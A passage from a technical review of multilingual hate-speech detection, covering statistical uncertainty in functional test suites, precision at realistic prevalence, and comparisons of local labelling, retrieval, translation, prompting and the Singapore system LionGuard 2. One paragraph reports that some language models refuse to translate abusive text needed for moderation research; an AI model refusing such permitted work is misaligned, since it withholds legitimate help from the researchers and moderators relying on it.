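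The formula works for accuracy, which is an average over cases. Macro-F1 and J are not simple averages, so resampling is easier for them. The researcher draws templates at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the cases from each one and recomputes the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Wang and Song used 2,000 rounds to compare targeted groups.

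Results for a single functionality are far less certain. In Singlish, Malay and Mandarin, annotators checked only ten cases each of harmless profanity, abuse of objects, abuse of individuals and abuse of non-protected groups, so one case moves accuracy by at least ten points. The Mandarin accuracies for abuse of non-protected groups are all multiples of one-sixth, so only six cases seem to have passed the quality check. Mistral got none of them right, but its true accuracy could still be as high as 46%, even if the six cases were independent.

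### Seeds, pairs and many comparisons

Training also adds uncertainty, because results vary with the random seed. In the 14-language study, Bokaei and colleagues report the standard deviation over five seeds for every score in their main comparison. These deviations range from 0.2 to 0.8 points, while most of the gains are between 1 and 6 points.

As with the Persian scores in the same study, this spread leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test posts. In the Korean and Chinese cluster, for instance, the Chinese score rises from 75 to 78. This is well beyond the variation between seeds, but with only 318 test posts, each score has a margin of error of roughly five points.

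Generative models can also give different answers to the same case if they pick their words at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends averaging several answers per case or, where possible, using the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The second method works well for a classifier that answers with one of two labels.

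Comparing two models on the same cases removes much of the uncertainty from the choice of cases, because both models tend to find the same ones hard. The standard error of the difference between models A and B is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their results. Suppose that each model's score has the Tamil margin of 4.2 points. If one ignores the pairing, the margin for the difference is 6.0 points. It falls to 4.2 if the models' results correlate at 0.5 across templates, and to 2.7 if they correlate at 0.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where averaging over repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

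A paired comparison suits fine-tuning experiments because the model can label the same sentences before and after fine-tuning. It requires both answers to each case, not just the average scores. A three-point gain could therefore be convincing in one experiment and meaningless in another, even on the same suite.

The number of comparisons also matters. *SEAHateCheck* compares nine models before and after fine-tuning in eight languages, which makes 72 comparisons. If fine-tuning had no effect, three or four of them would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. The SGHateCheck table of results by model, language and functionality contains 480 accuracies, so comparing each before and after fine-tuning would produce about 24 false findings in the same case.

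Picking out the largest of several gains makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for improvement. Suppose nine models have not changed and each measured gain has an independent standard error of two points. The largest of the nine gains will be about three points on average. Researchers can choose the main comparison in advance or require stronger evidence for each comparison. The simplest way to do the latter is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons.

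### From seven in ten to one in a hundred

A gain that passes these checks may still occur because the model flags more cases as hateful, not because it better separates hateful from non-hateful ones. If hateful recall and non-hateful accuracy both rise, the model has improved. If one rises and the other falls, J is a better measure than macro-F1.

Even an increase in J may not help a platform. About 70% of the cases in these suites are hateful, but only a small share of real posts are. If a share π of posts is hateful, the precision of a classifier is

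precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus non-hateful accuracy. SGHateCheck's average rates after English and mixed-language fine-tuning show how much this matters. The table applies them to 10,000 posts of which 1%, or 100, are hateful.

| | English fine-tuning | Mixed-language fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on the suite | 0.307 | 0.480 |
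| Hateful posts caught | 11 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 188 of 9,900 | 2,138 of 9,900 |
| Precision at 1% hateful | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Precision at 70% hateful | 93% | 82% |

Mixed-language fine-tuning gives a much higher macro-F1 than English fine-tuning and more than doubles J, but when 1% of posts are hate speech, its precision is about a third as high. At such low rates, precision is roughly the prevalence of hate speech, π, times the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 5.7 after English fine-tuning and 1.9 after mixed-language fine-tuning, which has almost four times the recall but eleven times the false-alarm rate. To reach 50% precision at 1% prevalence with a recall of 0.413, a classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.4% of harmless posts.

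The table probably exaggerates the problem, because the harmless cases in a suite are much harder to classify than ordinary posts, most of which are about everyday topics such as lunch or football. If the mixed-language classifier flagged only 1% of ordinary posts, its precision would be 29%. Researchers would therefore need a random sample of real posts, not just the suite, to estimate the precision a platform would get, or even to tell which of the two classifiers would be more precise.

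### Performance on an ordinary day of tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected such a sample for *HATEDAY*. After removing retweets, they randomly drew 240,000 tweets posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

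On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, with shares ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common, with 2.5 times as many as hateful ones in French and 19 times as many in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested publicly available classifiers, including Perspective, and two prompted language models on three kinds of data. They measured average precision, which does not depend on any one threshold. They sorted the posts from highest score to lowest, calculated the precision of the list down to each hateful post, and averaged those values. Average precision was 87.2% on the HateCheck suites, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

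Much of the fall in average precision, from 87.2% on HateCheck to 9.4% on the random tweets, comes from the rarity of hate speech on Twitter. A classifier that ranks posts at random has an average precision close to the share of hateful posts, which is about 70% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the random tweets. A score of 9.4% is therefore well above chance. The fall alone does not show that the models are worse at distinguishing hateful from harmless posts on Twitter, but it does show how many false alarms moderators would face there.

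The best model for each language averaged 23.1% across the five European languages but 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. No threshold brought both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

Offensive tweets were a major cause of false alarms, making up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) found the same weakness in an experiment on English tweets. A model trained only on hateful and clean tweets scored well on a test containing only those two types, but its performance collapsed when the test included offensive tweets.

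Tonneau and colleagues also calculated the workload for human moderators who review the highest-scoring tweets. Moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. If they read 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% in most samples.

The amount of labelled data for a language or country did not correlate significantly with performance on the random tweets. The match between the groups targeted in research datasets and those targeted on Twitter was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This result rests on only 12 samples, but it suggests that adding training posts may help little if they attack different groups from those targeted on Twitter.

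These figures are limited to one platform on one day, and some samples contain very few hateful tweets, with 31 in the Kenyan sample and 430 in the Indian one. The definition of hate also differs from HateCheck's because it includes attacks on political groups, which make up as much as 66% of the hate in German. A classifier that follows HateCheck's definition would miss those tweets by design. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

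### Two suites for the same language

If a gain reflects a general improvement, it should appear on more than one suite. Mandarin allows a comparison of this kind, because SGHateCheck's Mandarin templates are revised versions of those in Multilingual HateCheck, filled with local groups and slurs. Ng and colleagues tested the five models on both suites after fine-tuning on English, Malay and Mandarin. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

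| | SGHateCheck Mandarin | Multilingual HateCheck Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| Neutral mentions of groups | 0.490 | 0.690 |
| Positive statements about groups | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 0.421 | 0.224 |
| Denouncements that refer to hate speech | 0.180 | 0.308 |

The overall scores are close, but scores on some functionalities differ widely. The models correctly labelled an average of 96% of the neutral mentions in SGHateCheck, so the 20-point gap on neutral mentions does not mean that they often mistake a mention of a local group for hate. The score is low because, as in the Singlish version of this test, a single false alarm cuts a model's macro-F1 from 1 to about 0.5. An average of 0.690 is what one would expect if two of the five models made no errors on Multilingual HateCheck and the other three made a few.

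The gap on slurs is similarly fragile. The SGHateCheck accuracies on this test are multiples of one-fifth, so there may have been only five cases. Llama 2 got them all right, but if it had missed one of five, the average macro-F1 would have fallen from 0.421 to 0.310. Plain accuracy is a better measure than macro-F1 for a test whose cases all have the same correct label.

The two kinds of test cases in *SEAHateCheck* give more contradictory results. After the same fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.1 points on the Indonesian cases made from templates but lost 11.9 on those written by a language model. SEA-LION gained 4.2 points on the first set and lost 11.2 on the second. A researcher with only one of the sets could have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which set it was.

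The cases written by a language model are less reliable. In a sample of the Indonesian ones, annotators gave an average score of 0.83 out of 1 for having the intended label, but only 0.47 for matching the intended functionality. The published results for these cases also contain at least one error, and the two Llama models have nearly opposite patterns, so their rows may be swapped. The contradiction is a reason to check a gain on a second test, but it does not show which result is right.

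### Training on the tests

A developer can raise a suite score by training on examples that resemble its cases. To find out what a model learns from this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, fine-tuned BERT on two collections of English tweets and then on HateCheck itself. In each experiment, they left part of the suite out of training:

- one functionality, such as harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement;
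- one targeted group;
- one whole class of functionalities, such as everything that involves negation.

Training on part of the suite improved accuracy on held-out functionalities and groups, but not on held-out classes. The gains therefore extended to closely related tests but not to different kinds of test. The model's macro-F1 on ordinary tweets fell significantly.

HateCheck, for example, includes hateful sentences with a space between every letter, because people write this way to avoid detection, but it has no harmless sentences of this kind. After training on the suite, the model treated spaced-out letters as a sign of hate. One tweet asked for a scholarship in spaced-out letters, and the model's probability that it was non-hateful fell from 98% to 1%.

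*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) extended the experiment to sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. Some models passed the suite's tests while their performance on ordinary data collapsed. Mixing ordinary examples with the suite's cases during training prevented the collapse and improved results on functionalities the models had not trained on.

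Few developers would train on the test cases themselves, but a team may try several training sets, prompts or thresholds and keep whichever gets the best suite score. The suites are also public, so they may be in newer models' pretraining data. In both cases, a gain on the suite overstates the gain on other text.

### Why a pass proves little and a small gain can still matter

A functional test suite is better at revealing weaknesses than at proving abilities. A model that flags nearly every sentence quoting hate speech to condemn it clearly has trouble with such sentences, but passing the test shows only that a model can handle the templates, groups and slurs in that test. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using functional tests alongside held-out tests on real posts, not instead of them. Their suite doesn't cover images or the conversation around a post, and it includes only seven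 groups in each language.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a similar warning from HateCheck's creators that claiming more about a model than its test results support would be a misuse of the suite. High overall scores can also hide serious gaps, such as the attacks on women that Hy4 missed.

A gain of a few points can be important if it is concentrated in one type of case. Mistral misclassified all of SGHateCheck's Mandarin sentences that quote hate speech to denounce it. These make up about 4% of the Mandarin cases, so classifying them all correctly would raise overall accuracy by only about four points, but it would keep people who argue against hate speech online from having their posts flagged for quoting it.

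Small reductions in false alarms also matter more on a platform than on a suite. Suppose a classifier catches half of all hateful posts and flags 2% of harmless ones. Reducing the 2% to 1% raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on a suite with 70% hateful cases. On a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, it raises precision from 20% to 34%. Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply that users posted about 51 million English tweets on the day they studied, so the same reduction would mean roughly half a million fewer harmless tweets flagged a day.

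### A reporting checklist

A report of a gain on a functional test suite should include:

- the numbers of cases and templates, both overall and for each functionality;
- the same model's score before fine-tuning, and a 95% interval for the difference, based on paired answers and whole templates;
- the number of training seeds and the spread between them;
- hateful recall, non-hateful accuracy and J for each language, along with the share of hateful cases;
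- the number of comparisons, and which of them the researchers chose before seeing the results;
- results for each targeted group on identical templates;
- the false-alarm rate on a random sample of ordinary posts in the new language, and the precision it implies at a realistic share of hate speech;
- results on a second test in the same language, such as held-out posts or another suite;
- any use of the suite to choose training data, prompts or thresholds.

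## Labelled data in the new language, translation and prompting compared

Instead of relying on transfer, a developer who needs a classifier for a new language can label some posts in that language, translate its posts into English, prompt a stronger model without fine-tuning it, or build a system from local data. A gain of a few points from fine-tuning on mixed languages, or on a cluster of related ones, matters only if none of these options would have gained more for the same effort.

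### The first few hundred labels

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how well a model detects hate speech when few labelled posts are available in the new language. They fine-tuned XLM-T on between 10 and 2,000 posts in one of five languages, with ten random samples of each size. In some runs they first fine-tuned it on 20,000 English examples from one of three collections. For these runs, the table gives macro-F1 with the collection that annotators wrote to be hard for hate speech classifiers.

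| Test | 20 local posts | 200 | 2,000 | English first, then 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Held-out posts* | | | | | | |
| Spanish | 48 | 70 | 81 | 66 | 75 | 82 |
| Portuguese | 42 | 67 | 73 | 63 | 70 | 72 |
| Italian | 40 | 70 | 78 | 63 | 73 | 77 |
| Arabic | 43 | 69 | 70 | 52 | 66 | 70 |
| Hindi | 47 | 47 | 56 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| *Multilingual HateCheck* | | | | | | |
| Spanish | 30 | 41 | 63 | 83 | 82 | 80 |
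| Portuguese | 27 | 54 | 62 | 76 | 77 | 76 |
| Italian | 30 | 50 | 51 | 79 | 80 | 75 |
| Arabic | 23 | 23 | 24 | 60 | 50 | 31 |
| Hindi | 23 | 23 | 24 | 57 | 53 | 33 |

Without English examples, going from 20 to 200 labelled posts in the new language raised the held-out score by 22 to 30 points for every language except Hindi. The next 1,800 posts added between 1 and 11 points. Adding English examples raised the score by 5 to 23 points when there were only 20 posts in the new language, and by almost nothing when there were 2,000.

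A simple formula fits these held-out scores well:

score = β₀ + β₁ × ln(N)

Here N is the number of local posts, and each doubling of N adds β₁ × ln 2. For Spanish after English fine-tuning, β₁ is 0.0363, so a doubling adds about 2.5 points, whether from 100 posts to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Each further point therefore requires more labels than the last. Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling a small batch and checking the score before deciding whether to label more. β₀ is the predicted score with one local post, although they read it as the score with none, where ln(N) is undefined.

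XTC, which was fine-tuned on a mix of languages, scored 68 to 70 on the suites in its three training languages. The model trained on 20,000 English examples and 20 local posts scored 76 to 83 on the same suites, although both models started from XLM-T and learned from about the same number of examples. In Arabic and Hindi, the two models scored about the same. The content of the examples evidently mattered more than the number of languages they came from, since models trained on the other two English collections and 20 local posts scored only 54 and 60 on the Spanish suite.

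Adding more labelled data in Arabic and Hindi lowered the suite score towards 23, the score a model gets if it never answers "hateful". Röttger and colleagues blame narrow collection methods. The Hindi posts came from trending hashtags about Covid and politics, and the Arabic posts came from keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. A shift in the threshold probably contributed too, because only 12% of the Hindi posts and 22.5% of the Arabic posts are hateful.

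This approach needs little computing. Fine-tuning 120 versions of XLM-T took about seven hours on a university's ordinary processors. The approach does need native speakers to label posts, and more posts than the table suggests. The figure of "20 local posts" leaves out the 300 or 500 labelled posts that each experiment used for validation and the 1,000 or more it used for testing.

### Adding similar examples from other languages

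A developer with a few posts in the new language can also use them to search for useful posts in other languages. In *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) built a pool of 265,671 labelled posts, two-thirds of them English. They used a multilingual model to turn every post into a vector, then searched the pool for the posts closest to those in the new language, excluding any in that language. They fine-tuned XLM-T on both sets together.

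Averaging their results over eight languages shows how the benefit of 2,000 retrieved posts depends on the number of local ones:

| Local posts | Local only | With 2,000 retrieved | Average gain | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.8 | 62.1 | +12.3 | +6.7 to +20.5 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 64.4 | +6.3 | +2.6 to +14.2 |
| 200 | 66.5 | 67.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 to +4.6 |
| 500 | 68.4 | 70.1 | +1.6 | −0.1 to +3.9 |
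| 2,000 | 71.0 | 72.4 | +1.3 | −1.1 to +4.1 |

Adding 2,000 foreign examples, retrieved for their relevance, to 20 labelled local posts raised the score to about the level expected from 100 labelled local posts.

Retrieving more posts did not reliably improve the score. The best average came from 2,000 retrieved posts in four languages and from 20,000 in three. Some of the losses look like failed training runs. For example, adding 20 retrieved posts to 2,000 Italian ones lowered the score by seven points, while adding 200 raised it by two.

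The variety of languages in the pool made little difference. In the four languages for which Ghorbanpour and colleagues report both, retrieving 2,000 posts from English alone scored within a point of retrieving them from all languages. Retrieval also roughly tied with the older method of fine-tuning on 20,000 English examples first (66.6 against 66.5 on average), but it used a tenth as many foreign examples and nobody had to choose the English dataset.

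The comparison with local-only training is fair in that both models are trained on the same local posts. Both also rely on a validation set of 500 labelled posts, which a developer with only 20 labels would not have.

### Translating into English

Translation avoids the need for training labels in the new language. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) translated texts from 17 languages into English and compared running English classifiers on the translations with classifying the original texts. Their datasets cover toxic language in general, including hate speech. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly set threshold cannot explain these results.

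The outcome depended on the classifier that translation had to beat:

- Translation won in 13 of 16 languages against existing classifiers trained on a different kind of data.
- It won in only three of seven languages against classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test.

The first comparison somewhat favours translation. Bell and colleagues compared the best result from each side, and translation had more chances to do well because they combined several translation systems with several English classifiers. With one fixed classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

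The advantage of translation grew with translation quality and with the amount of web text in the language. It was therefore smallest for languages with little text, where labelled posts are usually scarce too. A translation system also has to handle the expressions that cause transfer to fail. If it renders the Italian "porca puttana" as "damn it", the English classifier should label the post correctly, but a literal translation would reproduce the error that Nozza found.

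Some language models refuse to translate abuse. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, which reduced refusals in every language and raised AUC in 11 of 17, mostly languages with plenty of text. The original Llama performed poorly when prompted to label texts directly. In six of the seven languages with the least text, translating the texts and then labelling them with a small English classifier was more accurate than this direct prompting.

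Training data can also be translated into the new language. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil for a moderation system in Singapore. Adding the translations lowered the system's F1, and they suspect that the translations softened the abuse or missed its context.

Translation needs the least local expertise of these options, although native speakers still have to label a test set. Its main expense is running a translation system on every post.

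### Prompting a model without fine-tuning

In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025), Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser compared four prompted multilingual models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two smaller models, XLM-T and mDeBERTa, fine-tuned in the test language. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach.

| Language | Hateful share of the dataset | Real posts: fine-tuned | Real posts: prompted | HateCheck: fine-tuned | HateCheck: prompted |
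|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 42% | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Italian | 42% | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| Spanish | 42% | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 32% | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Arabic | 23% | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| Hindi | 12% | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| French | 11% | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |

Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on real posts in four of these languages and in Turkish, where it scored 92.7 to prompting's 81.8. Prompting scored higher on every functional suite, by 15 to 58 points. The gaps were largest in the three languages whose datasets contain the fewest hateful posts. The fine-tuned models scored close to 23 in those languages, so they must have labelled almost nothing hateful. Some of prompting's lead on the suites therefore comes from the fine-tuned models' high thresholds for labelling text hateful, rather than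 from better understanding.

On real posts, the fine-tuned models had the advantage of learning each dataset's labelling rule and its share of hateful posts. The prompted models also had advantages, because the table uses the best of many prompts for each language, and some of those prompts included examples retrieved from the full training set, which a developer without labels would not have. Prompting was competitive until the smaller models had 100 to 200 training examples in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German.

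Knowing how a dataset was labelled can matter more than using a stronger model. In the 14-language study, Bokaei and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Both averaged 65, while LLaMA fine-tuned on labelled data in the test language averaged 85. Transfer is a fairer comparison for GPT-4o, since neither approach uses labels in the test language, and which did better depended on the training language. LLaMA fine-tuned on Urdu scored 85 in Hindi, against 67 for GPT-4o, and LLaMA fine-tuned on Arabic scored 80 in Persian, against 55. Fine-tuned on English, it scored 69 in German, against 75 for GPT-4o. A developer relying on transfer would have to know in advance which training language to use.

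Edman and colleagues found something similar in English. HIPPO averaged 15 points more than OpenAI's GPT5-mini, which scored 55.3 when prompted without definitions or examples. But nearly all of that lead disappeared when they left each test dataset's own examples out of training.

A stronger model helps more on functional tests, where the definition is consistent and most cases are clear. For SEAHateCheck, Ng and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o3 without fine-tuning it. The table compares o3 with the best of the nine open models after fine-tuning. One of the nine, Seagem, had extra pretraining on Southeast Asian text.

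| Test language | o3, not fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned open model | Lead for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 83.3 | 66.3 (SeaLLM) | +17.0 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 78.3 (Gemma) | +7.7 |
| Indonesian | 89.0 | 81.7 (Gemma) | +7.3 |
| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.4 (Seagem) | +4.6 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 82.4 (Seagem) | +0.2 |
| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 88.7 (Gemma) | −1.1 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 82.3 (Gemma) | −2.1 |
| Singlish | 83.1 | 86.2 (Gemma) | −3.1 |

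The open models were fine-tuned on thousands of labelled posts in the test language, or in English for Singlish, an advantage that a model relying on transfer would lack. Even so, o3 led clearly in four languages and was level in Tagalog. Its lead in Mandarin is exaggerated, because fine-tuning made most of the open models worse there, and Gemma scored 77.0 without it. But the open models are cheap enough for a platform to run on its own computers, and their three wins over o3 are a good result.

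DeepSeek is a large general model, but it scored only between 66 and 77, and Gemma without any fine-tuning beat it in seven of the eight languages. A developer therefore needs a labelled test set in the new language even to choose which model to prompt.

Adding examples to the prompt does not reliably improve detection. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.67 on Urdu in Latin letters with examples in the prompt and 0.56 without them. Edman and colleagues, working in English, could not find a prompt with examples that did as well as one without. Both studies used small models. In English, the four 2026 models that Wang and Song audited reached a J above 0.9 without fine-tuning.

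Prompting needs few labels and no training, but the developer pays to run a large model on every post and cannot control when the provider changes the model.

### Why stronger models gain less

Fine-tuning corrects some of a model's errors and introduces others. Suppose a model gets a share e of cases wrong, and fine-tuning corrects a share f of those but spoils a share h of the cases it had right. Its accuracy then changes by

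gain = e × f − (1 − e) × h

With f at 30% and h at 5%, the result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Accuracy before | Errors corrected | New errors | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13.5 | 2.75 | +10.75 |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 90% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

In this example, the same fine-tuning no longer helps a model that starts above about 86%. In practice, f is likely to be smaller for a strong model. It already recognises slurs and threats, so its remaining errors involve sarcasm, local allusions or disputed labels, and it learns little about these from a few thousand mostly explicit posts. If the training data follow a different definition from the test, a model that already applied the test's definition also has more correct answers that fine-tuning could turn into errors.

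The SEAHateCheck results in Tamil fit this account. SeaLLM rose by 13.0 points from 54.9, while Seagem rose by 0.3 from 81.1. The Spanish results of Röttger and colleagues also fit. Going from 20 to 2,000 local posts added 33 points to XLM-T without earlier English fine-tuning and 16 points with it. But a weak starting score doesn't always reflect weak ability. It may come from a poor prompt or unusable output, which fine-tuning fixes without teaching the model anything about hate speech.

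Gains measured on older, weaker models therefore say little about what the same training data would add to a strong current one.

### A system built for Singapore

LionGuard 2, the system for which Tan and colleagues tried translated training data, instead trains only a small classifier with 850,000 weights. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which training leaves unchanged, turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and the classifier labels the vector. Singapore's government uses the system to screen text going into and out of chatbots.

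The training set has 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums, with about 3,800 from public English datasets. Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators and labelled the texts using the three models that agreed most with the humans. The set contains almost no Malay, Chinese or Tamil beyond words mixed into Singlish. These languages are therefore nearly new to the classifier, so its scores on the SGHateCheck cases are evidence about transfer.

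Tan and colleagues report F1 for the harmful class only. The last column estimates what a system would score by flagging every case, given the share of hateful cases in each suite.

| Test language | LionGuard 2 | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 98.8 | 89.6 | 85.9 | about 88 |
| Malay | 92.1 | 70.4 | 79.1 | about 82 |
| Mandarin | 97.4 | 80.3 | 80.1 | about 86 |
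| Tamil | 64.5 | 3.8 | 72.1 | about 81 |

The Malay and Mandarin figures may be swapped, because two tables in the paper disagree about which of these languages got which score on another test. Either way, LionGuard 2 did very well in both. In Tamil it scored below Llama Guard 3 and below a system that flags everything, so "partial" support is a fair description. These scores are not comparable with o3's, which come from a different F1 calculation and a comparison with different systems.

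The comparison with other moderation systems favours LionGuard 2, because its rivals were not designed for Singapore and Tan and colleagues had to map each system's categories of harm onto their own. They also tested what their local data contributed by training the same architecture on different data. Local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, public English datasets alone 45.3, and both together 81.5. Part of the gap between local and English data may reflect size, since the final training set has about five times as many local comments as public English texts.

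Retraining takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours to fine-tune on the Singlish data using a high-end graphics chip, and it scored four points higher on one Singlish test and slightly lower on another. Obtaining local knowledge takes more resources than the training. The team needed a list of harms suited to Singapore, local comments, human annotators to check the automatic labels, and native speakers, who wrote 391 further test cases.

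The system also depends on a good embedding model. When Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on vectors from different embedding models, its F1 on a second Tamil test ranged from 3.8 to 66.6 and was highest with OpenAI's model.
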